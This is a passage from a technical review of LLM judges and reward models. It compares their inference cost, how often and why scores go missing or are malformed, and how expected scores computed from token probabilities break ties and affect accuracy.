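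Repeated sampling adds substantial computation and time only if the judge writes a rationale before the score, because each sample then needs its own rationale. Without rationales, one prefill provides the distribution from which all samples of a one-token score are drawn. In the example, five rationales add 85% to the arithmetic and take 10 seconds if generated one after another, or a little over 2 seconds in parallel.

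To average over every score from 0.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1, a program needs the probabilities of 51 short strings. If it reruns the whole prompt for each string, this takes 51 × 0.08 seconds, or about 4 seconds. If it reuses the prompt's cached vectors and processes all the strings in parallel, it adds only about 150 tokens and around a hundredth of a second.

### Timings of heads and generated scores

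Su and Lease timed several methods on a machine with four Nvidia H100 GPUs and averaged the results over four backbones of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The two tasks were rating the similarity of two English sentences from 0 to 5 and rating English-to-Chinese translations from 0 to 100. Their own head, RELISH, processes the states of all the tokens several times before it outputs a number. The table gives the number of examples scored per second.

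| Method | Sentence similarity | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 15.57 | 15.57 |
| RELISH head | 15.35 | 15.34 |
| Generated score | 3.17 | 2.38 |
| RAFT | 2.92 | 1.17 |
| RAIL | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| Generated score, many examples in the prompt | 1.03 | 0.62 |

Generated scores take five to six times as long as scores from a regression head, even though they include no rationale. This is probably because the prompt requires exactly three decimals, as in "3.000", which takes several tokens, and every token after the first needs a decoding step. On the 8-billion-parameter example, a prompt of 200 tokens takes about 0.011 seconds to prefill and five further steps take 0.04 seconds, so the written score takes nearly five times as long. The measured ratio for sentence similarity was 4.85, but the close match may be partly luck because the timing appendix gives no batch size. A judge asked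 for a single digit would avoid most of this delay.

The figures for RAFT and RAIL are also for scores with decimals, so they are weak evidence about RAFT on a scale of 1 to 5. The slowest method in the table is slow because the model has to process the many worked examples in its prompt.

Heads can also differ in inference time. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, timed three kinds on Nvidia A800 GPUs, one request at a time, on 256 examples. An ordinary scalar reward model took 39 milliseconds per example. A quantile model, which outputs a set of percentiles of the likely reward instead of one number, took 48 milliseconds. Their diffusion model took 64 milliseconds. It refines random numbers into rewards over ten steps, by default for 32 samples at once to get a distribution.

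The diffusion head has only 12 million parameters, compared with 7.5 billion in the backbone, but it accounts for 22 of the 64 milliseconds. Its steps run one after another, as in decoding. Cutting them from ten to five saved about ten milliseconds and lowered the average score on six benchmark measures only from 66.2 to 65.9. Going from one sample to 32 added about one millisecond because the samples run in parallel.

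Rationales produce much larger gaps than any of these. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, measured the time per example on two H100s:

| Judge | Output | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | scalar | 0.015 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 0.25 |
| RM-R1, 7B | written reasoning | 5.1 |
| RM-R1, 32B | written reasoning | 10.3 |
| Think Twice, 8B | two rounds of reasoning | 9.5 |
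| Think Twice, 14B | two rounds of reasoning | 15.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge is 340 times slower than the scalar judge of the same size and 20 times slower than a scalar model ten times as large. Jiao and colleagues don't state a batch size here either, but times this long suggest that they ran one request at a time, which is when the gap is widest.

A survey of reward models by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, collects further comparisons from other papers, and the ratios range from 5 to about 1,100:

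- For the Structural Reward Model, the survey lists 18.7 seconds per 1,000 samples for a scalar model and 92.5 for a generative one. On an industrial dataset the times were 21.3 and 106.1. Both ratios are about 5.
- For RLBFF, a reward model that checks answers against stated principles, it lists under 0.1 seconds per task, against more than 10 seconds for judges that write thousands of tokens. The ratio is over 100.
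- For CAMEL and RM-R1, it counts output tokens: 1 against about 900 on the benchmark RewardBench, and 1 against about 1,100 on RM-Bench.

These three ratios measure different things. The first is based on the time for a thousand samples, which a server can process in batches, and the second on the time for one task. That difference alone could explain much of the gap between 5 and 100, although the rationales surely differ in length too. The third ratio, 900 to 1, compares output tokens rather than times. CAMEL generates only one output token, so the ratio compares a long text with a short one and doesn't show whether a regression head beats a score token.

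### Reasoning in vectors

A judge could try to reduce inference compute by fitting more reasoning into each decoding step. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) presented one such judge, LatentGRM, which compares two answers against a rubric (a list of criteria for the task) but reasons in vectors instead of words.

In ordinary decoding, the model chooses one token and uses that token's embedding, its input vector, as the next input. LatentGRM instead uses the average of the embeddings of its ten most probable tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It repeats this until its most probable token is the marker that ends the reasoning, then writes "Response A" or "Response B" as text. A little random noise in the weights makes each run different, so the verdicts from several runs can also be counted as votes.

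Training starts from 35,612 written evaluations with an average of 773 tokens. A program cuts each one into pieces of about eight tokens, preferably at the end of a sentence or criterion. An encoder then learns to compress each piece into one vector, such that a decoder can still recover the rest of the evaluation and the verdict. This shrinks the average evaluation to 97 vectors. Finally, the judge learns to produce these vectors from the two answers and the rubric. With five votes, cutting at natural boundaries instead of after every eighth token raised average accuracy on four test sets by 1.8 points.

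For comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained a judge that generates its evaluation as text, using the same data and backbone (Qwen3-8B) as LatentGRM. Both judges ran on eight GPUs and voted five times on every pair. The table lists the text-generating judge first and LatentGRM second.

| Test set | Steps per vote | Time, plain library | Time, vLLM | Speedup, vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 660 / 74 | 8,196 / 1,002 s | 540 / 88 s | 6.2 |
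| Chat Hard | 582 / 64 | 11,088 / 1,308 s | 590 / 96 s | 6.1 |
| Precise instructions | 721 / 79 | 13,416 / 1,524 s | 813 / 127 s | 6.4 |
| Focus | 695 / 75 | 37,572 / 4,476 s | 2,350 / 338 s | 6.9 |

LatentGRM takes about one-ninth as many steps as the judge it was compared with. With a plain software library, that made it 8.2 to 8.8 times faster. With vLLM, a serving program that batches requests, it was 6.1 to 6.9 times faster, because batching had already reduced decoding time and both judges took the same time to process the prompts. As a control, Yuan and colleagues forced both judges to take 50 steps, and their times differed by only 1.7%, so the speedup comes from taking fewer steps.

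The table also shows that switching from the plain library to vLLM made the written judge 15 to 19 times faster, a bigger speedup than latent reasoning brought. The plain setup was slow, running the five votes on each pair one after another. Still, a developer with a slow judge should probably look at the serving software before training a new model.

With five votes, LatentGRM was slightly more accurate overall than the written judge, averaging 69.0% on eight test sets against 68.1%, though it scored about two points lower on Chat. Yuan and colleagues also trained a judge that gives its verdict immediately. With a single vote, this judge averaged 69.8% on the four test sets in the table, against 70.4% for LatentGRM and 67.4% for the written judge. LatentGRM's lead over it grew to 1.7 points with five votes. The timings don't include the immediate judge, but it would have been the fastest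 of the three.

LatentGRM also lacks a rationale that people can read. A separate model can translate the vectors back into text, and it scored 98.9 out of 100 at recovering whether each criterion was met. However, that test used vectors compressed from the written evaluations, not vectors that the judge had produced itself. A different experiment suggests that the judge's own vectors influence its verdict. Yuan and colleagues changed one criterion, let the judge reason, and then replayed its vectors under the original rubric. The verdict still shifted towards the answer that the changed criterion favored.

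Evaluator models can also save steps by reasoning only about the hard cases. Wu and colleagues' two-speed model does this, and they report average token savings of 19.2% and 22.5% for two versions of it.

### Caching and prefill-only requests

A judge's prompts often begin with the same instructions and rubric. With prefix caching, the server processes this shared beginning once and reuses the stored vectors for later requests. The beginning must match exactly, because each token's vectors depend on all the tokens before it, so the fixed material has to come before the answer under evaluation. The prompts with many worked examples, the slowest in Su and Lease's table, would be good candidates for caching. Caching can also make a model look faster in a benchmark if the test prompts are still in memory from a trial run, and Yuan and colleagues cleared their cache after warming up.

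Prefix caching makes all judges faster, but it increases the relative difference in speed between them. If 1,000 of the 1,500 prompt tokens in the earlier example are shared, prefill drops from 0.08 to 0.027 seconds, while the rationale still takes 2 seconds. For a single request, the judge with a rationale is then almost 80 times slower than the one without, up from 27 times without caching.

If the backbone is frozen, a developer can also store its final internal state for each text. The states for the 256 examples in the diffusion experiment took up 4.4 megabytes, and using them to score the examples again took about 22 milliseconds each instead of 64. This saves time when a developer scores the same texts repeatedly, for instance while trying out different heads.

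With either a regression head or a score read from the first output token, the model only has to process the prompt, so the request is prefill-only. Ordinary serving software can handle score tokens if the developer limits the output to one token and requests the most probable alternatives for it. A regression head needs software that can load the additional layer and return its number.

Servers built for text generation unnecessarily keep the cached vectors of every layer for prefill-only requests, which have no later decoding steps to use them. A prefill-only server needs to keep only the vectors of the layer it is computing. For Llama 3.1 8B and a 1,500-token prompt, this takes about 6 megabytes instead of 200. The freed memory can be used for longer prompts or for caching beginnings that many prompts share. Scheduling is also easier, because prompt length largely determines how long a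 job will take, whereas the length of a rationale isn't known in advance.

### What token counts leave out

A count of output tokens leaves out the prompt, so it can overstate differences in arithmetic and running time. At the survey's ratio of 900 output tokens to 1, the example judge, with its 1,500-token prompt, needs only 60% more arithmetic for the longer output. A single request takes about 90 times as long, at about 7.3 seconds instead of 0.08.

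Token counts also don't account for model size. A token from a 70-billion-parameter judge takes about nine times as much compute as one from an 8-billion-parameter judge, so a small judge can use less compute to write a sentence than a large one uses to write a digit.

Total compute also depends on the number of calls to the judge. In their survey, Liu and colleagues note that picking the best of $N$ answers takes $N$ scores if the judge rates each answer separately, but a full ranking takes on the order of $N^2$ comparisons if the judge compares two at a time. With 16 answers, that is 16 scores or 120 comparisons. A knockout tournament needs only 15 comparisons, but the result may depend on how the answers are paired. Search methods that score partial answers call the judge even more often. For such uses, they recommend a cascade, in which a scalar model that takes little compute discards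 most candidates and a generative judge examines the rest.

Outside inference, judges also differ in training time and memory use. A prompted judge needs no training and can share a server with other applications, while a judge with a fine-tuned backbone needs its own GPU memory. Training time can also vary widely among trained judges. Su and Lease found that, with full training sets, RAFT took 18 times as long to train as their head on sentence similarity and 49 times as long on translation, largely because their head leaves the backbone frozen.

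Jiao and colleagues argue that slow judges are acceptable in reinforcement learning, because an inaccurate reward does more harm than a late one and because modern training systems can compute rewards while other work continues. However, the judge still occupies GPUs for as long as it generates text. In a training run, scoring 100,000 answers one at a time, at 5.1 seconds each on two GPUs, would take about 280 GPU-hours.

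## Audits of outputs: missing and malformed scores

A judge can generate a rationale for several seconds and still not produce a score. Deshwal and Chawla listed this among the problems with generated scores, but they didn't report how often their judge reached its 256-token limit. Audits from 2026 report failure rates from almost zero to about a third of replies. Much of the difference seems to come from the token limit and the parser, the program that extracts the score from the text.

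### How scores go missing

Early judges often failed to give a score. In *Three Ways of Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Chat*, Plátek, Hudeček and colleagues (2023) prompted open models to rate chatbot replies, but the models often wrote the next line of the conversation instead. When the question was about grammar, most outputs were unusable. Plátek et al. give no overall failure rate, but they attribute the method's poor results mainly to the missing ratings.

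Later models do much better when the prompt asks only for a number. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, asked seven judges for a single integer from 1 to 10, with a limit of 16 tokens. The share of replies without a valid score ranged from 0.9% for GPT-4.1 to 2.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. There were four causes, whose shares varied by judge:

- a grade in words, such as "Score: high" (22–42% of failures)
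- a number off the scale, such as 0 or 11 (19–28%)
- a range, such as "7–8" (11–21%)
- reaching the token limit before the score (11–47%)

These shares are rough. For Qwen3-14B, the last share is about 0.8% of all replies, but the same table shows only 0.4% of the model's replies reaching the limit.

The results fit a remark by Lukasik and colleagues in the RAFT paper that high-quality models tend to answer with numbers even without training on the task. Very small models may fail to do so even after training. In *Regression Language Models for Code*, Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B to predict measurements such as a program's memory use. Both models frequently wrote units, other text or malformed scientific notation, though the paper doesn't give a rate. To work around this, the team sampled 128 replies per program and took the median of those that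 contained a number.

Good models can also fail to give a verdict if they reason before answering, because the reasoning uses up the token limit. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small judges with limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens. With the 10-token limit, models that always reason ran out of tokens before giving any verdict.

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports the same problem in a much stronger model. Seven judges checked support dialogues against a list of criteria. Six low-cost models, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, failed to deliver 20 of 76,032 verdicts (0.03%). Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be turned off, failed to deliver 9.5%, almost always because it had reached the limit. Its failure rate was 34% when the prompt asked for a verdict without a rationale, because Han and Kim had set the smallest limit for that prompt. The average over all seven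 judges was 1.4%, far above the rate for the six low-cost models and far below the rate for Opus.

Other failures involve only the format of the reply. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) made 612 calls to Devstral Small 2, which had to reply in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Their parser rejected 211 replies (34%) because the model had wrapped the JSON in the marks that chat programs use to display code. It rejected 188 of 306 replies to one prompt and 23 of 306 to another. In a pilot study reported in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare two answers and name A, B or a tie in free text, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The parser could not read about 24% of the verdicts.

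Format failures can also be extremely rare. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers 486,620 calls to a judge that graded answers about cybersecurity, and at least 99.99% of the replies were valid JSON. But valid JSON can still lack a verdict. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes judges that returned the correct JSON structure with empty fields, refused to answer, or repeated themselves until they reached the output limit.

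### Wrong scores that look valid

A parser can also record a score that the judge never gave. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a program searched each verdict for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Since the second word contains the first, the program read every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT". For a small model on a trivia test, it counted 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and none incorrect. The researchers noticed the error only because a perfect score was impossible for such a model.

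Unfinished replies can pass parsing in the same way. In *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), one judge reached its token limit in 63.3% of 2,000 replies, but the parser extracted a result from them anyway, possibly a provisional verdict from the middle of the reasoning. The researchers discarded all the results that judge produced with written reasoning. Serving software normally reports why generation stopped, so a program can detect unfinished replies even when parsing succeeds.

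Off-scale scores are less serious. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), five judges rated feedback written by small models for dental hygiene students. Most of the ratings used five levels: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Qwen3.8-27B gave values between these levels in 8.0% of its scores. Rounding them to the nearest level changed no judge's average on any criterion by more than 0.015. A score between two levels might be a finer rating rather than an error, in which case rounding discards information.

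### How gaps bias the results

Suppose a judge scores 95% of a chatbot's answers, with an average of 4 out of 5, and would have given the missing 5% an average of 2. The true average is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 2 = 3.9. The reported average depends on how the developer treats the gaps:

| Treatment of missing scores | Reported average |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 4.00 |
| Replace them with 3, the middle of the scale | 3.95 |
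| Count them as 0 | 3.80 |

If an evaluator scores answers from 1 to 5 and 5% of the scores are missing, the average depends on how the developer treats them. In this example, the scored answers average 4 and the unscored ones would have averaged 2. Dropping the missing scores makes the average too high by the missing share times the difference between the two groups' averages, which is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. Counting them as zero gives 3.8, which is too low, since the average would be 3.85 even if every unscored answer deserved a 1. If every one deserved a 5, the average would be 4.05. The developer can report the range from 3.85 to 4.05 without assuming anything about the missing scores. Its width is the missing share times the width of the scale, or 0.05 × 4 = 0.2.

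An error of 0.1 matters if one chatbot is missing more scores than the other. If both are missing the same kinds of scores, the error largely cancels in the comparison and may not matter. DeShong and colleagues found that the gaps were not random. Gemma-4-31B-it left out only 1.6% of its scores, but 10.4% of the responses were missing at least one. Most of the gaps were in the ratings for correctness and completeness, and they were more common with longer prompts. Qwen3.8-27B left out 25 scores for following instructions, and 19 of those were for responses from one of the two models being compared. For each criterion, DeShong and colleagues used only responses that all five judges had scored. This compares the judges on the same responses, but the results then apply only to responses that every judge could score.

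*Retrieved but not ranked* also reports a test of problem-solving models in which the effect was large. With one kind of prompt, the reported accuracy was 63.6%, but accuracy among complete answers was 82.9%. Neither figure is necessarily the model's true accuracy, because harder problems may need more tokens. Raising the token limit in steps reduced the share of unfinished answers from 80% to 50% and then to 31%, which suggests that the remaining problems were harder.

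Researchers have no common rule for judges' invalid answers. Xu and colleagues exclude them. The RAFT paper's definitions convert non-numeric text to 0.0 by default. Plátek and colleagues used a default score of 3, and random scores for grammar. *SLMJury* has a separate "Undefined" verdict. Usami and colleagues count an invalid answer as a miss on questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. They also decline to evaluate a judge if more than 1% of its output is invalid. In one of their earlier tests, this rule disqualified a judge that had picked the better answer 98% of the time.

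How a benchmark scores invalid answers can change a judge's accuracy by several points. Suppose a judge gives a valid verdict on 90% of pairs and is right on 80% of those. Its accuracy is 80% if the benchmark drops invalid answers, 77% if it gives them half credit, the expected score of a random guess, and 72% if it counts them as wrong.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) calculates a range for a measure that gives a model credit for a math solution only if a majority of judgments approve the reasoning. A judgment that runs out of tokens has the same effect as a rejection, so the researchers recalculated the measure with all such judgments counted as approvals. The difference between the two results is the largest effect the token limit could have had on the measure.

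### Remedies and their side effects

The obvious remedy is a higher token limit. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), which tests text generation rather than judging, a reasoning model returned nothing in 36–50% of cases with a limit of 1,536 tokens. With 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192, this fell to 1.8–5.4%. A higher limit takes more decoding time and may not be enough. *Retrieved but not ranked* tried DeepSeek-v4-flash as a judge, and the model was still reasoning after 24,000 tokens and 227 seconds on a single query.

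Retries work only if the next attempt can turn out differently. If each attempt fails independently 5% of the time, one retry reduces the failure rate to 0.25%. But if the same 5% of texts fail every time, the rate stays at 5%. DeShong and colleagues ran their local judges with greedy decoding, and rerunning the missing items reproduced the same gaps. Random sampling gives a retry a better chance of succeeding, but retrying then favors rationales that happen to be short enough to finish.

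Constrained decoding prevents format errors. At each step, the program gives zero probability to any token that would break the format and chooses among the rest. Akhauri and colleagues use constrained decoding in their main model, which writes a number as a sign, an exponent and a fixed series of digits, so every output is a valid number. After Ayyagari required Gemini 2.5 Pro to follow a fixed structure with A, B and tie as the only possible verdicts, the failure rate fell from about 24% to about zero.

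The drawback of constrained decoding is that it can hide failures. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.90 to "I", the start of "I can't rate this", 0.06 to "2" and 0.04 to "4". Without constraints, it refuses. Constrained to the digits 1 to 5, it writes "2", which looks like any other 2. The expected score also hides the refusal, because dividing by the total probability of the score tokens gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8. A program can guard against this by recording that total, here 0.10, and treating the score as missing when the total is too low. Constrained decoding also doesn't prevent a missing score when the judge runs out of tokens during its rationale.

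A less strict method is to put a fixed phrase such as "Score:" just before where the score belongs. This is especially useful for expected scores, because the program has to know which token's probabilities to read. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that a judge told to answer with a single letter did not always start with that letter. The phrase makes a number likely but does not guarantee one. Plátek and colleagues used prompts of this kind, and their open models still produced malformed replies. If a program adds the phrase to reasoning that was cut off by the token limit, the score it gets is based on incomplete reasoning.

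Developers who train a judge with reinforcement learning can also penalize replies that lack a valid score. This teaches the judge to finish in time and use the right format. But a judge can avoid the penalty by writing any valid number, so the penalty has to be small compared with the reward for a correct score. Otherwise, the judge may learn to cut its reasoning short or to guess when it should decline.

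For code marks around JSON, no training is needed. The parser can simply remove them.

### Heads and bad input

A regression head has none of these output problems because it always returns a number, but it also has no way to indicate that an input can't be scored. If a bug leaves the answer field empty, the model still processes the surrounding instructions, and the head turns the resulting state into a score. That score might be an ordinary-looking 2.7. A classification head also returns probabilities for an empty answer, and its scores always fall within the scale, so an out-of-range score can't reveal the error as it could with a regression head.

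Plátek and colleagues added a small regression network to their frozen models because of the malformed replies. They assumed that a model's internal states contained useful information about quality even when its text was unusable. The network always returned a number, but its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.17 with human ratings, compared with 0.08 for simple prompting of the same models and 0.34 for the competition's baseline. One reason was that some training labels ran from 0 to 2.2 instead of 1 to 5, an error that was not visible in the network's output.

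Long inputs are another risk, because if a program cuts off the end of a prompt and the answer comes last, the head scores an incomplete answer as if it were whole. Deshwal and Chawla limited the input of their regression model to 1,488 tokens, the 99th percentile of length in their data. When they raised the limit to 1,656 for testing, performance on one test set improved by almost 1%, perhaps because fewer inputs were cut off.

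Judges that write their scores can make similar mistakes. Usami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 80 pairs of blank answers, and it picked a winner every time, although it could have declared a tie. In the dental hygiene study, 35 responses ran to their token limit, mostly with repeated or unrelated text after the feedback. Granite-4.2-30B gave these almost the same average score for correctness as the other responses (0.936 against 0.935). But all five judges gave them lower scores for following instructions. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, gave them an average of 0.271, against 0.955 for the other responses.

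A judge that generates text can output a verdict such as "cannot score" for bad input if the prompt offers that option. With a regression head, ordinary code has to catch bad input before the model runs, by checking that the answer field isn't empty, the prompt fits within the limit, and the answer wasn't cut off at a token limit.

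## Re-analysis of score probabilities: ties and fineness of scores

Whole-number scores lose information even when every reply is valid. If true quality varies evenly along the scale, rounding to the nearest whole number causes an error anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 points. Its typical size (root mean square) is

$$\sqrt{\int_{-0.5}^{0.5} e^2\,de} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}} \approx 0.29$$

The rounding error is usually small next to a judge's other errors. Independent errors combine by their squares, so a judge typically off by 0.8 points before rounding is off by about 0.85 afterwards. In an average over 1,000 answers, the rounding errors mostly cancel and leave an error of about 0.01 points. They don't cancel if nearly all of one chatbot's answers deserve a 3.7 and nearly all of another's deserve a 4.3, because both then average 4.

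The effect is larger for comparisons between single answers. The answer in the first worked example got a 4, with an expected score of 3.65. Suppose the judge gives a second answer probabilities of 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.35 on the scores 1 to 5. The second answer also gets a 4, but its expected score is 4.10. If the judge drew one score at random for each answer, the second would win 46% of the time and the first 23%, and they would tie the rest of the time.

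The expected score breaks the tie but could put the two in the wrong order. Researchers can check this without running the judge again by calculating scores from the same probabilities in two ways and comparing both results with human preferences.

### Expected scores against most likely scores

The fullest check of this kind is the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues. They used GPT-4o and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B) as judges. The test data were 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which all human raters agreed. A judge got one point for picking the better answer and half a point for a tie.

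The judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, scored both answers in one prompt, or named the better answer. Counting each method with and without a rationale, and each of RewardBench's four categories separately, there were 120 cases. In 92 of them, the expected score, or its equivalent for verdicts, was more accurate than the most likely score or verdict. Nearly half of the exceptions were in RewardBench's hard chat category, where the small judges' accuracy was often close to chance and their probabilities carried little useful information.

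The table gives the accuracy (%) when the judge scored each answer separately.

| Judge and test set | Most likely, no rationale | Expected, no rationale | Most likely, rationale | Expected, rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5 | 83.2 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 72.2 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 71.9 | 81.5 | 74.9 | 78.7 |

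Ties explain almost all of the accuracy gained by using the expected score instead of the most likely score. Without a rationale, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the expected score picked the better answer 69% of the time. Because a tie counts as half correct, using the expected score on these pairs should raise accuracy by 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 percentage points. The actual gain was 7.1 points. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the expected score was right on 72% of those, which gives a predicted gain of 3.7 points and compares with an actual gain of 4.0. On pairs without a tie, the two scores were about equally accurate.

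A further experiment supports this explanation. When GPT-4o ranked whole lists of answers, which leaves no ties, the expected readout had no clear advantage. When GPT-4o ranked MT-Bench answers directly, accuracy was 85.9% with the expected readout and 86.8% with the written list.

More elaborate uses of the distribution added little. Wang and colleagues lowered each expected score according to how far the distribution extends below it, a form of risk aversion. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama.

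### Verdicts in words

Ties are a bigger problem when the judge answers only yes or no. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 candidate answers for use as training data. With yes-or-no verdicts, several candidates tied for the top score in 77–78% of prompts, so the program had to choose among them at random. The probability of "yes" would separate most of these candidates. *Auditing the Judge* leaves the sampled verdict out of its main comparisons because the verdict discards most of the information about how candidates rank.

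Kendall's tau-b, a common statistic, can hide the problem of ties. Tau-a subtracts the number of pairs a judge orders wrongly from the number it orders correctly and divides by the number of all pairs. Tau-b uses a smaller divisor when there are ties. If a judge orders 4 of 10 pairs correctly and ties the other 6, tau-a is 0.4 but tau-b is $4/\sqrt{4 \times 10}$, or 0.63. Gondara and colleagues found that the yes-or-no format ranked best by tau-b but last by tau-a and by agreement on the top candidate.

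Comparing two answers in one prompt causes a different sort of tie. Judges often favor whichever answer comes first (or second), so developers ask twice with the order reversed and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. Suppose a judge prefers answer A with a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when B does. The verdicts contradict each other, but the average probability, 0.65, favors A. When Llama wrote a rationale and chose among "better", "worse" and "equal", averaging the probabilities from both orders before choosing raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

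*TrustJudge* does much the same and also reports fewer contradictions within groups of four answers, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The share of groups with a contradiction fell from 20.3% to 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 11.7% to 2.8% for GPT-4o. Most of the original contradictions involved ties.

### How rationales narrow the distribution

Using the expected score improves accuracy less when the judge first writes a rationale (see the accuracy table). Wang and colleagues attribute this to a narrower score distribution. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores was 0.82 points on the 9-point scale without a rationale and 0.31 with one. For Llama, it fell from 0.81 to 0.48.

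Some narrowing is to be expected from the arithmetic. Write $s$ for the score and $R$ for the rationale. The total variance of the score has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(s) = E_R[\text{Var}(s \mid R)] + \text{Var}_R(E[s \mid R])$$

The first is the uncertainty that remains after a given rationale, and the second is the disagreement between rationales. Probabilities read after a single rationale capture only the first. If half of the judge's rationales would support a 7 and the other half a 4, and the score always matches the rationale, each run looks completely certain.

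For Llama, rationales reduced the share of ties from 35% to 27%, but the expected score broke the remaining ties correctly only 60% of the time. Dropping the rationale raised average RewardBench accuracy across the four judges by 6.5 points for expected scores and 1.4 points for most likely scores. When Wang and colleagues used the expected score, judges did better without a rationale in 30 of 40 cases across both scoring formats.

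The small judges usually did need the rationale when they had to name the better of two answers. Without it, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. The study also used only one prompt per format, which asked for a short explanation, and its judges date from 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about judges trained to reason at length. Some of those judges do benefit from a rationale.

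The distribution over scores can be very narrow even when the model writes no rationale. Zawistowski (2024), in *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM*, found that open models put nearly 100% of the probability on one score, and therefore divided the logits by a temperature of 10 before the softmax. If the logit for "4" is 10 higher than the logit for "3", "4" is normally about 22,000 times as probable, but only 2.7 times as probable at this temperature.

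On 1,600 news summaries, this raised the correlation with human ratings of relevance from 0.06 to 0.28 for Mistral 7B and from 0.46 to 0.56 for the larger Mixtral. Part of the gain may come from canceling a bias toward certain answer positions. Averaging over two prompts that listed the options in opposite orders raised the correlation for Mistral's greedy scores to 0.25 without changing the temperature.

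At very high temperatures, the expected score on a five-point scale is approximately a linear function of the logits $u_s$:

$$E[s] \approx 3 + \frac{1}{5T}\sum_{s=1}^{5}(s-3)\,u_s$$

The logits are themselves linear in the internal state, so this readout approaches a regression head whose weights come from the ordinary output layer.

### Finer written scales

A finer scale would seem to be the simplest remedy for ties. Wang and colleagues repeated their test with scores from 1 to 99. For RewardBench without a rationale, the table shows the share of pairs that tied, followed by how often the unrounded expected score picked the better answer in those ties.

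| Judge and readout | 9-point scale | 99-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most likely score | 17%, 72% right | 20%, 73% right |
| GPT-4o, rounded expected score | 16%, 67% right | 3%, 53% right |
| Llama 3.1 8B, most likely score | 35%, 69% right | 24%, 70% right |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rounded expected score | 26%, 64% right | 7%, 61% right |

When the models had eleven times as many scores to choose from, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. The accuracy of its expected scores also fell, from 88.0% to 86.7%, while the accuracy of Llama's expected scores stayed at 79.3%.

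The main reason is that judges favor round numbers. On MT-Bench, with a rationale, GPT-4o gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 0.036 each and neighboring numbers 0.002 each, so the 19 multiples of 5 between 1 and 99 together received about 68% of the probability. Gondara and colleagues measured how many levels judges use and found that a 0–100 scale was equivalent to only 7–12 equally used levels. That is two to three times as many as a 1–5 scale provides, although the 0–100 scale has about twenty times as many possible scores.

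*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that judges' scores cluster on particular numbers even when the scale is unusual. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 58.5% of the scores were 7.0, and on a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, the most common score was 4.6. Converted to a 0–100 scale, these scores become 80 and 90, whereas the most common score on a five-point scale, 5, becomes 100. Part of the apparent difference in judgment therefore comes from the choice of endpoints.

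*TrustJudge* makes the best case for finer scales. It counts how often a judge's separate scores conflict with its own direct comparison of the same two answers. The paper appears to test expected scores and a 100-point scale separately before combining them:

| Conflicts (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written score, 5 points | 29.7 | 23.3 | 28.0 |
| Expected score, 5 points | 26.1 | 17.1 | 25.5 |
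| Written score, 100 points | 24.5 | 17.9 | 24.0 |
| Expected score, 100 points | 23.8 | 14.9 | 22.6 |

Both changes reduce conflicts, but some of the reduction comes simply from breaking ties. A tie in the scores counts as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so even breaking ties at random would remove half of those conflicts on average.

It is also unclear how much ties matter in practice. *TrustJudge* used the scores to choose training data for a Llama model. The model's win rate against a reference model was 24.2% with the 100-point expected score and 20.9% with the 5-point written score, each with a standard error of roughly 1.5 points on 805 test questions. Gondara and colleagues trained 66 models on data chosen with five scoring formats. They found that judge-selected data beat randomly selected data, but they couldn't detect any ranking among the formats.

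### Number bias and the choice of range

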